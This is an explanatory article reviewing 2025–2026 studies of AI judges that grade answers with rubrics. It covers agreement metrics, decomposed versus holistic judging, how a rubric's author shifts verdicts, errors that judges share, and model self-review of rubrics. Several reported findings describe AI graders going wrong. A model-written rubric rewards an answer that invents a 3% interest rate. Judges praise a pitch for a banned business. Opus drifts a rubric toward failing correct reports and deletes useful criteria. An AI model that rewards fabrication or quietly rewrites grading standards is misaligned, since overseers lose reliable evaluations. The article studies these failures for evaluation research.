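OpenAI measures agreement between an AI judge and doctors with macro-F1. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the doctors agree with and the share of the doctors' "met" verdicts that the judge also gives. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which reuses the HealthBench grader on Google's medical search summaries, explains that macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The AI judge GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while doctors compared with other doctors scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the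 theme. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the AI judge's score mostly reflects disagreement among the doctors, which limits how well any grader can match them.

Agreement also depends on how many verdicts graders can choose from. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that macro-F1 between people and AI judges rose by about 20 percentage points when graders chose between two verdicts instead of three, and concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity. Much of the rise probably comes from simply having fewer options, since a random guesser would score 0.50 with two equally common labels and 0.33 with three.

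AI judges can also agree on most criteria while differing in how generous they are. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) had two AI judges apply 931 expert-written criteria to reports from three research systems. The judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, almost the same as the HealthBench doctors, but their kappa was higher, at 0.53, because their verdicts were more evenly divided. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing things or going into depth. One judge gave OpenAI's system 62.0% of the available credit, and the other gave it 77.1%.

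In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) tested how much of this kind of agreement comes from the rubric itself by having three AI judges grade answers to 100 writing tasks. When each judge wrote its own rubric before scoring, the judges' scores correlated at only 0.224 for answers from one model and 0.254 for answers from another. When the judges still wrote their own scoring criteria but had to organise them under the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity), the correlations rose to 0.543 and 0.702. Giving all the judges one complete rubric made little further difference, with correlations of 0.606 and 0.649.

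Averaged over the two models, the correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.62 when judges used the common headings. The gain of 0.38 is about 62% of the higher figure, which is why Song and colleagues attribute 62% of agreement to rubric structure. They call the resulting consensus an illusion, but that claim is stronger than the experiment supports. Judges with separate rubrics are partly answering different questions, so nobody would expect their scores to match closely. The experiment does show that a high correlation between judges can come from a shared rubric, so researchers can't treat it as independent confirmation of a score.

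In a more damaging example from Song and colleagues, a model wrote an investment pitch for a company offering for-profit school tutoring in China after the government banned that business in 2021. Three judges using a shared checklist scored the pitch above 9 on a scale of 1 to 10 and praised its formatting and confident projections. Song and colleagues then had each judge set out knowledge about the subject and write its own rubric before grading. Two of the scores fell to 6.5 and 3.7, while the third stayed at 9.9. The judges agreed far less than before, but two of the three scores were more accurate.

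Across all tasks, this procedure lowered the correlation between judges by 21% for one model's answers and 34% for the other's. Song and colleagues had no human labels, so they can't tell whether the grades became more accurate in general. They report that agreement rose in education and academic writing, where professional standards are clearer, and fell only slightly in literature. Those results are hard to reconcile with the large overall drop, and the pattern across subjects needs replication.

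Measured agreement also depends heavily on whether researchers compare average scores or scores on individual answers. When Song and colleagues averaged each model's scores over all 100 tasks, the three judges ranked 32 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. On individual answers, the correlation was 0.72. The lower figure is the relevant one for training, because models learn from grades on individual answers.

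### The official answer

A rubric often contains the correct answer as well as a list of criteria, and the two may contribute very different amounts to agreement. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) separated them using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Two AI models, each run at three levels of reasoning effort, answered every question and then graded all the answers. They also graded a blank answer sheet, which always received zero, and a sheet of official answers for the questions that had them, which averaged 99% of full marks. The judges therefore handled the extremes correctly, but no human markers checked the scores in between.

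Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers instead of from the judges:

reliability = variance between answers / (variance between answers + error variance).

Reliability was 0.466 for six questions whose source published no rubric, and at least 0.944 for the other questions. On those six, the judges' scores for the same answer were still only 0.080 of full marks apart on average, about the same as with detailed rubrics. Reliability was low because the judges gave every answer nearly the same mark. Answer scores had a standard deviation of 0.043 on these questions, compared with 0.22 or more on the others.

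If the grading error has a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups, the formula gives a reliability of 0.43 when the standard deviation across answers is 0.043, and 0.95 when it is 0.22. Low reliability in this case meant that the judges had given the answers nearly the same scores.

Those six questions were mostly essays, which might have been hard to separate anyway. Lin therefore took 12 questions with detailed rubrics and had the judges grade the same answers again with parts of the rubric missing. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer but no criteria. With neither, it fell to 0.628, scores rose by 7.4% of full marks, and judges with more reasoning effort began to grade differently from those with less.

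This direct comparison between a rubric and a single overall score from an AI judge suggests that the criteria contributed little once the judge had the official answer. The average gap between judges' scores on the same answer was slightly smaller with the criteria, at 0.122 against 0.145 without them. If a study gives a reference answer only to its rubric graders, the benefit of that answer could easily be mistaken for a benefit of splitting the grade into criteria.

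Results on individual questions support this reading. Without the official answer, the judges still separated good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question, which Lin thinks they could solve themselves. On questions where they could only check answers against the official one, removing it shrank the spread of scores to about a third. The evidence is narrow, because only five of the 12 questions had answers that differed much in quality, and three were essays that never had an official answer. The essays received nearly identical scores even with a 26-level rubric, either because they were equally good or because the judges couldn't tell them apart.

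### From agreement to accuracy

If a yes/no criterion has a right verdict, one of two doctors who disagree on it must be wrong. Two HealthBench doctors disagree about 22% of the time, so on average a doctor is wrong in at least 11% of cases and right in at most 89%. By the same reasoning, the experts choosing between research reports could be right at most about 86% of the time.

Agreement between graders doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy, because both can be wrong at once. Estimating accuracy from agreement requires an assumption about their errors. If each doctor is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so 78% agreement would imply that each doctor is right 87% of the time. But the independence assumption can fail badly. The judges who all praised the illegal tutoring business had very high agreement and made the same mistake.

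*JudgmentBench* offers a partial check, because the researchers knew which outputs the model had written to a higher standard. Despite moderate reliability, the lawyers' rubric scores ranked the intended better output higher in only 54.2% of comparisons, while their preferences did so in 66.9%. On any single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons between quality levels were ties, so the rubric often missed the differences the researchers had tried to create.

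Preferences may have done better because the lawyers favored longer outputs. The intended better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. When the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker outputs to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged them again, preference for the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. This doesn't prove that the lawyers were rewarding length alone, since longer legal analysis can be more thorough and the rewriting may have improved the weaker outputs in other ways. The intended order is also only a rough stand-in for correctness, because the researchers created it by instructing the model to be more or less thorough, precise and decisive, rather than by checking the law in each output.

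## Decomposed and holistic AI judges tested against known labels

A fairer test gives every grader the same reference answer and checks the verdicts against labels fixed in advance. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang 2026, first posted in March) uses this test to compare AI judges that split the text into claims with AI judges that give one overall verdict. Each judge read a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. The main results involve no pairwise preferences.

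### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

Zhang wrote instructions for four designs:

- **Splitting the answer:** the judge breaks the answer into separate claims and checks each against the reference. FActScore, a 2023 method for measuring the accuracy of long texts, made this approach popular.
- **Holistic:** the judge gives one verdict without listing claims, after considering correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and robustness to style.
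- **Splitting the reference:** the judge breaks the reference into claims and checks whether the answer covers each one.
- **Splitting both:** the judge does both checks in one reply.

Of Zhang's designs, splitting the reference into claims is the closest to grading with a rubric like those of Gunjal and colleagues, because each claim works as a yes/no criterion. But none of the designs has a rule for combining results across claims, so the judge lists the claims and then chooses the label itself.

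An invented example shows why it matters whether the judge splits the reply or the reference answer into claims. A patient asks how to take a medicine, and the reference answer is "Take one tablet twice a day with food, and don't drink alcohol." A chatbot replies, "Take one tablet twice a day with food." A judge that checks only the claims in the reply finds three (one tablet, twice a day, with food) and nothing wrong, because the reference supports them all. A judge that splits the reference finds four claims and sees that the reply leaves out the one about alcohol.

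Splitting the reference has the opposite weakness. If the chatbot repeats the whole reference and adds "You can stop as soon as you feel better," its answer covers all four reference claims, and the judge has no instruction to check the added claim.

### How Zhang made the labels

The questions came from three public datasets, 200 from each. TruthfulQA has questions about subjects that many people misunderstand. ASQA has ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several readings, and QAMPARI has questions with many correct answers. Each question had two candidate answers, so each dataset had 400 rows.

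One candidate was always an exact copy of the reference, and Zhang labeled it supported. For TruthfulQA, the other candidate was a wrong answer, usually a common misconception, and Zhang labeled it unsupported. For ASQA and QAMPARI, the other candidate contained only the first half of the dataset's short answers, and Zhang labeled it partly supported. For example, one ASQA reference says construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started in July 1923 but work on the arch didn't begin until October 1928. The partly supported answer is true but gives only the 1923 date.

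These labels therefore measure completeness on two of the three datasets. They also don't penalize strictness. Every supported answer is a word-for-word copy of the reference, so a judge that rejected anything shorter than the reference would score 100% on ASQA and QAMPARI. A judge that called everything supported would score 50%.

### Results against the constructed labels

The table gives the percentage of rows each judge labeled correctly on ASQA and TruthfulQA. Zhang ran Sonnet 4.6 with only two of the designs.

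| Dataset | Judge | Splits the answer | Holistic | Splits the reference | Splits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Opus 4.6 | 77.75 | 85.00 | 97.50 | 90.00 |
| ASQA | GPT-4.1 | 56.50 | 72.00 | 93.25 | 80.25 |
| ASQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 55.00 | 69.75 | 86.75 | 75.50 |
| ASQA | Sonnet 4.6 | 71.50 | 81.00 | not run | not run |
| TruthfulQA | Opus 4.6 | 97.50 | 97.00 | 98.50 | 98.00 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 97.75 | 96.75 | 97.25 | 98.00 |
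| TruthfulQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 96.25 | 93.00 | 95.50 | 96.75 |
| TruthfulQA | Sonnet 4.6 | 97.50 | 94.50 | not run | not run |

On ASQA, the holistic judge scored 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points higher than the judge that split the answer. The judge that split the reference scored 12.5 to 21.25 points higher than the holistic judge and used 28% to 29% more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). When GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite split the answer, they did little better than if they had labelled everything supported. They identified only 16% and 12.5% of the incomplete answers, compared with 87% and 74.5% when they split the reference.

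On ASQA, the judge that split both texts did worse than the judge that split only the reference, although it also ran that judge's check. On QAMPARI, the holistic judge and the judge that split the reference both scored above 99%, and the judge that split the answer scored 1.75 to 7 points lower than the holistic judge.

The ranking changed on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers contradict the reference. Judging claim by claim was at least as accurate as judging holistically with all four models, but the advantage was statistically significant only for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6, at about three points each. In one case, the question was which side of the road you have to drive on. The reference answer was that it depends on the country, and the wrong answer was that you have to drive on the right. Opus 4.6 rated the wrong answer partly supported when judging holistically, but unsupported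 when checking the claim. Zhang hypothesizes that checking claims one at a time helps a judge notice contradictions.

Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics cites Zhang's work as evidence that holistic judges do better when completeness matters. Holistic judges did do better than judges that split the answer into parts, but the most accurate design on ASQA was decomposed in a different way, so the results don't support a general preference for holistic judging.

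### How fair the comparison was

The holistic judge's instructions listed completeness among the things to consider, while the main instructions for splitting the answer did not mention it. The holistic instructions were closer to the short overall scales used in medical examinations than to a bare request to say whether an answer is good. A judge without such a list might well be more lenient about omissions. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), three AI judges that were asked for a free-form verdict passed between 75% and 100% of reports that had missed a finding.

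To check whether the missing word explained the gap, Zhang tested a second version of the answer-splitting prompt that asked for "factual accuracy and completeness". On a sample of 50 ASQA rows, Opus 4.6 still scored 78% with this prompt, compared with 88% to 94% with three versions of the holistic prompt.

In another test, Zhang kept the holistic instructions but made the judge report its findings in the fields meant for lists of claims. On the same 50 rows, accuracy fell from 88% to 80% for Opus 4.6 and from 72% to 62% for GPT-4.1. These scores are close to the 78% and 58% the models got when told to split the answer. Much of the accuracy apparently lost by splitting the answer may therefore come from the reply format, although the sample is small and an eight-point drop is a difference of only four answers.

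The requested reply format also puts the verdict before the claims, so a model that fills in the fields in order gives a label before it has written out anything to base it on. Zhang makes no claim about what the models compute internally, and the experiment is better evidence about prompts than about careful claim-by-claim checking. Systems that extract claims in one step and verify them in another might do better.

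Access to the reference mattered more than any of these choices. When Zhang removed it from small samples, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 22.5 to 42.5 points, whether or not the judge split the answer. Lin's experiment with exam questions was consistent with this, since judges performed almost as well without the criteria as long as they had the official answer.

### When an incomplete answer is still correct

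Zhang also labeled 60 rows by hand, 20 from each dataset, and matched the constructed labels on 51. The other nine were all ASQA answers constructed to be partly supported, which Zhang judged fully supported. For example, one answer gives December 6, 1865 as the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment, which is all the question asked for, but the reference also includes when Congress passed it.

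Those nine rows reversed the ranking:

| Design | Correct by constructed labels (of 60) | Correct by Zhang's labels (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Splits the answer | 48 to 53 | 54 to 55 |
| Holistic | 50 to 55 | 52 to 53 |
| Splits the reference | 55 to 59 | 50 to 52 |

The ranges cover three judges. For each one, splitting the answer went from last to first, but it led the holistic judge by only one or two rows. One person made the labels, possibly after seeing the judges' verdicts, so they can't establish which design people would agree with more. But they show how much the result depends on whether a true but incomplete answer counts as correct.

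In a further test, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote answers to 50 ASQA questions. Zhang labeled the full answers "supported" and shortened versions "partly supported". The judges that split the reference accepted only 19% to 36% of the full answers, while the holistic judges accepted 30% to 74%. Some of those rejections were probably right, because nobody had checked that the full answers covered the reference. The labels were also inconsistent, because a quarter of the "shortened" answers were the full text with an extra full stop. Still, the large advantage of splitting the reference disappeared once the acceptable answers were no longer exact copies of it.

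Zhang's results suggest that decomposition improves accuracy when the judge splits the text that contains the claims at issue, which is the reference for omissions and the answer for false additions. Both kinds of error can matter in an answer about a medicine, and a rubric built only from a reference answer will tend to miss harmful additions unless its author writes criteria against them.

### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once

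A rubric already splits the question into criteria, but the judge can still read them separately or together. Rao and Callison-Burch compared these two approaches in their September 2026 study of rubric judges. The judge gave one verdict per criterion in both conditions, so neither was a holistic rating. The comparison tests for the halo effect.

One of their datasets was RiceChem, from Sonkar's *Automated Long Answer Grading with RiceChem Dataset* (2024). It contains 1,240 student answers to four exam questions in a college chemistry course, which teaching assistants graded on a total of 27 yes/no criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch used the 819 verdicts that Sonkar had set aside for testing. A positive change in the table means the judge was more accurate with the whole rubric.

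| Judge | Accuracy, one criterion at a time | Change with whole rubric, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | −0.9 | −3.4 to +1.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | +0.7 | −1.1 to +2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.0% | +2.2 | −0.4 to +4.9 |

All three intervals include zero and stay within five points of it, so judging the criteria separately had no clear benefit here, and at most a small one. There was more room for improvement through training. Rao and Callison-Burch report in their Autorubric paper that a small language model trained on graded RiceChem answers had reached 86.8%, perhaps because it learned how these particular teaching assistants interpreted the criteria.

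Across nine sets of human labels and three judges, reading the whole rubric at once instead of making separate judgments raised accuracy in 13 of 27 comparisons, lowered it in 11 and made no difference in three. Only two changes remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both were on essays by learners of English, where reading the whole rubric improved Luna's accuracy by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1. If halo effects were the main source of error, separate judgments should have been more accurate there. Separate judgments also cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

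Separate judgments help more when the judge is weak or the material is long. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that putting all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The drop was larger for a 3-billion-parameter judge, which also marked more criteria as met, than for a 20-billion-parameter one. They used the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct label, so an error those models shared would count as correct. In the same experiment, asking for the verdict before the explanation gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, which offers some reassurance about the order of fields in the prompts for ASQA and TruthfulQA.

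Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, used human labels instead. On research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens, grouping criteria in one call made little consistent difference to accuracy. On records of AI coding sessions averaging about 49,000 tokens, all six judges lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points. A judge may have to search the whole session for evidence on each criterion, which is harder to do for several at once.

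### Errors that judges share

The averaging argument for rubrics depends on errors being at least partly independent. Rao and Callison-Burch found evidence against this for different judges reading the same criterion. They took the classifier Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets and looked at three AI judges' verdicts on the same items, 252 in total. The judges repeated Jev's mistake in 96.0% of those verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. The expected rate is based on how often each judge gave the same wrong verdict on other answers with the same criterion and human label.

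The pattern held when the judges read whole rubrics (96.8%), when they reasoned for longer (97.2%) and when more expensive models replaced them (94.8%). With a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%.

Some of the answers counted as mistakes may be correct. On the datasets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters had disagreed about. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, in which case every judge that follows the criteria will differ from the labels in the same direction. This may have happened on the essays by English learners, where Jev and the three AI judges all gave lower marks than the raters did.

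Combining judges achieved little. Taking the median verdict of several judges never significantly beat the most accurate single judge. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried letting a classifier decide the cases it was confident about and passing the rest to an AI judge. With the cheaper judges, this gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers used the correct labels to choose the confidence threshold.

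AI judges also share errors when they judge holistically. When Kohli's nine judges compared 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a set of preferences with known correct choices, their errors correlated at 0.44, slightly more than when they labeled sentence pairs. The majority chose correctly 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. No experiment here measures shared errors under both methods on the same answers, so it remains unclear whether rubrics reduce them.

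Peng and colleagues found much less overlap among the mistakes of their three strongest judges, 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding sessions. They had removed ambiguous criteria beforehand, and two groups of people had labeled every item and settled their disagreements, which left fewer disputed labels for the judges to miss together. The overlap was still higher than independent mistakes would produce, which the judges' error rates suggest is no more than about 9% for reports and 15% for coding sessions. Clearer criteria may therefore reduce shared mistakes without eliminating them.

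## The same answers graded with rubrics by different authors

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Saeid Asgari and colleagues at Microsoft tested how much a rubric's verdicts depend on its author by having the same AI judges grade the same answers with rubrics from different authors.

The researchers invented 12 cloud computing systems and wrote an inventory of each one's settings. Every inventory contained two planted security problems that a report had to mention and several minor ones that it could leave out. For each system, they prepared two correct reports and four flawed ones: one missed a planted problem, one invented a problem, one put a problem in the wrong place, and one exaggerated the consequences. They therefore knew the right verdict on all 72 reports.

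The researchers wrote six yes/no criteria for each system, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 12 from the inventory alone. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, saw the inventory, the report and one of the rubrics. Both rubrics caught every flawed report, but they treated the correct ones very differently:

| How the judge applied the criteria | Correct reports passed, hand-written rubric | Correct reports passed, model-written rubric |
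|---|---|---|
| Yes or no on each, all required | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| One verdict after reading them as a paragraph | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| A score of 1 to 5 on each, at least 4 required | 95.8% | 8.3% |

Switching the judge among three Claude models changed these figures by only a few points. The second row is the closest to a holistic rating here, because the judge read the same criteria but gave a single verdict. When the criteria were the same, splitting the grade made almost no difference on this task.

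One of the invented systems had a payroll folder open to the public, and logging was turned off on the account that held it. The task was only to report what was wrong, and a correct report mentioned both problems. The model-written rubric also had criteria for whether the report recommended closing public access "as the primary remediation", noted that no account had a resource lock, and gave a remedy for every finding.

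The researchers had an advantage in this comparison because they wrote the reports, the labels and the hand-written criteria. Opus knew that incomplete reports should fail, but it had no list of optional weaknesses. Some security managers would also want the advice its rubric required. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people write better rubrics than models do. It is much stronger evidence that an author who doesn't know the intended standard will write a different one into the rubric, which the judge will then apply.

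The content of the criteria mattered more than their number. The judge caught 52.1% of the flawed reports with the first two hand-written criteria and 100% with all six, and it passed 95.8% of the correct reports in both cases. Even with only the four criteria Opus ranked most important, the judge failed about four in five correct reports.

Judges given no criteria made the opposite mistake. They passed every correct report, but also most or all of the reports that had missed a problem. When the standard was vague, the results also depended on which model was judging. When the judges scored groundedness, completeness and actionability from 1 to 5 and a pass required a 5, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

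### When every criterion must pass

The checklists in this experiment used an all-must-pass aggregation rule, under which one failed criterion fails the whole answer. Suppose criterion j wrongly fails a share e_j of correct answers. If those errors are independent, the share of correct answers that pass is

(1 − e_1) × (1 − e_2) × … × (1 − e_M).

If ten criteria each wrongly fail 5% of correct answers, and these errors are independent, about 60% of correct answers pass all ten (0.95^10). With twenty criteria, about 36% do. An author who checked each criterion separately would find little wrong with any of them.

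Asgari and colleagues also tested a shorter, model-written draft rubric, averaging 7.7 criteria per system, on a larger set of 108 reports. It passed only 5.6% of the correct reports. Allowing each report one failed criterion raised that rate to 69.4%, whereas three rounds of rewording by the model left it unchanged. But in the payroll example, the report that left out the logging problem failed only one hand-written criterion, so it would pass if one failure were allowed.

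A test set made up mostly of flawed answers can hide the fault completely. Accuracy on such a set is

(share flawed × share of flawed answers caught) + (share correct × share of correct answers passed).

The draft rubric caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a test set where 90% of the reports are flawed, but 52% on a balanced set, about the same as guessing. The hand-written rubric caught 83.3% of the flawed reports in the larger set and passed 97.2% of the correct ones. It would score 90% on a balanced set but only 85% on the mostly flawed one, lower than the draft. Researchers often build test sets by planting defects, so mostly flawed sets are common.

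The hand-written rubric missed a sixth of the flawed reports because it caught none of the 12 in the larger set that omitted a real problem the rubric's authors had not planned for.

### Checklists against human labels

The same study repeated the test on two public datasets in which people other than the researchers had judged the answers. *RAGTruth* (2024) contains AI responses based on supplied text. Two annotators independently marked the unsupported statements in each response, and for 91.8% of responses they agreed on whether there were any. SummEdits contains summaries that people labeled as consistent or inconsistent with a conversation. Opus wrote ten general criteria for each dataset, in order of importance. In the table, "good" means faithful or consistent, and the balanced score is the average of the two rates beside it.

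| Instructions to the judge | RAGTruth: good passed | RAGTruth: bad caught | Balanced score | SummEdits: good passed | SummEdits: bad caught | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One free-form verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% | 84 | 91.1% | 76.0% | 84 |
| First 3 criteria | 77.5% | 92.5% | 85 | 86.3% | 77.4% | 82 |
| First 6 criteria | 55.6% | 96.2% | 76 | 79.5% | 80.8% | 80 |
| All 10 criteria | 41.2% | 95.0% | 68 | 76.7% | 83.6% | 80 |

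No model-written rubric clearly beat a single overall verdict from an AI judge on either dataset. On RAGTruth, all ten criteria together caught 7 points more of the hallucinations but correctly passed 39 points fewer of the faithful responses.

Much of that loss came from the aggregation rule. When the judge read the same ten criteria as one paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful responses, apparently because one borderline inference was no longer enough to fail an otherwise good answer.

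The rest is partly a dispute about what "faithful" means. One question asked why the software company Oracle has two chief executives, and the supplied passages reported that its founder had stepped down and named two successors. The human annotators accepted a response that gave this as the reason, but the judge failed it on two criteria, one against inferences beyond the source and one against unsupported answers. A strict reader could defend the judge, because the passages never explain why the founder chose two people instead of one. On its own, the criterion against inferences failed more than half of the faithful answers to such questions.

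### Human and model authors on the same pairs

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how a rubric's author affects pairwise preferences. They gave AI judges 1,147 pairs of answers from existing preference datasets. The judges picked the better answer in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric the judge had written, or with one that human annotators had written from the question alone.

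| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The percentages measure agreement with human preferences, not correctness. When choosing pairs, the researchers also favored those in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, or had faulty reasoning. This selection explains why some judges scored below chance without a rubric, and it gives rubrics in general an advantage on this test. The gap between the last two columns is harder to attribute to the selection, because both columns used the same pairs and the same judge.

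Some of the model-written rubrics rewarded dishonesty. One user asked, roughly, what 120,000 in savings would grow to after 30 years, but gave no interest rate. The human-written criteria favored an answer that asked for the rate instead of guessing. The model-written criteria checked the calculation, so the judge preferred an answer that made up a 3% rate.

More criteria helped only when people had written them. Gemini 3 Flash went from 75.4% with two human-written criteria to 85.3% with eight, but sampling more of its own rubrics left it at about 57%. This fits the averaging formula, in which adding criteria does not reduce an error they all share. A model's mistaken idea of a good answer is such an error, because it affects all the criteria the model writes.

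### Letting a model review the rubric

Developers often ask a model to check a rubric for gaps and ambiguous wording. Asgari and colleagues had Claude models do this for four rounds, starting from the hand-written rubric for the security reports. After Opus's review, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. It fell to 5.6% after Haiku's review and to 63.9% after Sonnet's. The main additions were requirements for remedial advice. Across the 12 systems, the number of criteria requiring it rose from one to 13 after Opus's four rounds.

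The published verdicts for the payroll system show how the review damaged the rubric there:

| Report | Right verdict | Hand-written criteria met | Criteria met after Opus's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three correct reports | Pass | 6 of 6 | 6 of 9 |
| Omits the logging problem | Fail | 5 of 6 | 6 of 9 |
| Exaggerates the consequences | Fail | 5 of 6 | 5 of 9 |
| Invents an exposure | Fail | 5 of 6 | 3 of 9 |
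| Blames the wrong account | Fail | 2 of 6 | 2 of 9 |

When a report must meet every criterion to pass, all the reports fail the revised rubric. Scoring them by the share of criteria met would still rank the correct reports above three of the flawed ones, but the correct reports would now tie with the one that omitted the logging problem. Opus had changed the logging criterion to require a mention of two accounts. The correct reports mentioned one and the flawed report mentioned neither, so they all failed that criterion.

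Opus could repair its rubric with labeled examples but not through self-review. The researchers showed it 36 reports with pass/fail labels, alongside the verdicts its draft rubric had produced. In one revision, Opus made remedial advice optional and added an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. The share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to between 80.6% and 83.3%, and the revised rubric caught all 12 unplanned omissions.

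Further review undid much of this. Opus deleted the open question in nearly every system, calling it "vague" in one note, and the share of unplanned omissions caught fell from 100% to 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in the other. Sonnet kept the question but turned it into a closed list of expected items, and its share also fell from 100% to 25.0%. On RAGTruth, labels had raised the pass rate for faithful responses from 42.9% to 71.4%, but one round of self-review cut it to 46.4%.

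Opus's tests could not reveal that the rubric was wrong to require remedial advice, because Opus had included such advice in its own examples of good reports. It wrote 72 test reports, each with an intended verdict, and the judge agreed with at least 71 of those verdicts in every round, while the rubric continued to fail 94% of the correct reports.

All the authors, reviewers and judges in these experiments were Claude models, and models from another family might drift toward a different standard. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) describes models' evaluations as consistent within a model but fragmented across models.

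Drift also seems to depend on what the reviewer is allowed to change. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had Opus 5.5 rewrite only the criteria that five judges from three companies disagreed about, and did not let it add requirements. On news summaries, the judges' agreement with each other beyond chance rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts barely changed (−0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement changed reliably. The rewriting therefore did little harm. The added agreement among judges on news summaries resembles the agreement that a shared rubric produced in Song and colleagues' experiments.

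### Controls on revision

Asgari and colleagues looked for rules that would keep useful revisions and reject harmful ones. They first divided the responsibility for each failed report among the criteria. If k criteria fail a report, each receives

1/k.

This share is the criterion's Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result among contributors. If we add the criteria to an empty rubric in random order, the verdict becomes "fail" when we add the first of the k, and each of the k is equally likely to come first. The share counts as credit if the report was flawed and as blame if it was correct. A criterion has a unique catch when it alone fails a flawed report, so deleting it would let the report pass.

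When the models reviewed the security rubrics, they deleted 186 criteria. Of these, 78 were useful because they had a unique catch, and only two carried any blame for failing correct reports.

The most reliable control combined this calculation with a record of where each criterion came from. It froze criteria written by people or learned from labels, blocked the deletion of any criterion that caught an error no other criterion caught, and blocked new criteria that failed a correct report. On eight of the systems, this kept nine of ten revised rubrics within five points of their starting quality. On RAGTruth, it held the share of faithful responses passed at 71.4%. On SummEdits, that share fell from 78.4% to 68.6% with the control and to 58.8% without it, so the control prevented only about half of the loss.

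For the security reports, the calculation used labeled reports about each system. A benchmark like HealthBench, which has different criteria for each conversation, would need labeled answers for every conversation. A simpler rule, which requires no labels, lets the model delete or merge criteria but not add or tighten them. This rule did no harm on the security reports, but on SummEdits it still lowered the share of consistent summaries that passed from 78.4% to 70.6%, because merging produced longer and more demanding criteria.

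### Predicting the verdict without the answer

If the rubric largely determines the verdict, the verdict should be predictable without reading the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier for HealthBench to predict, from a criterion's text alone, whether a small AI judge, Qwen2.5-7B, had marked an answer as meeting it. Balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88% for answers from four models, compared with 50% for guessing.

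Part of this could happen without any error by the judge. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, and some HealthBench criteria describe faults, such as repetitiveness, that most answers won't have. A classifier could learn to recognize both kinds. In an extreme case from Asgari's rubrics, none of the reports gave advice, so a reader who knew this could predict the verdict on any criterion that required advice.

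Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran a second test whose results difficulty can't explain. Another model wrote two answers to the same question, one meant to meet a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge got both verdicts right in only 37.7% of the 493 pairs, and both wrong in 17.8%. Overall, it accepted about 59% of the answers written to meet the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it. When the researchers reversed the criterion and kept the answer, the verdict changed as it should in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

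Some of the constructed answers and reversed criteria may have been faulty, because a small model wrote them and the researchers only checked them informally. But the results don't fit well with Asgari's view that the judge largely applies the rubric as written. The most likely reason is the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 that may be too weak to apply medical criteria. Asgari's three Claude models, by contrast, gave the same answer on at least 97% of individual criteria. With a judge that weak, choosing a good rubric author would not be enough to make the grades accurate.

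### Small edits that pass a benchmark

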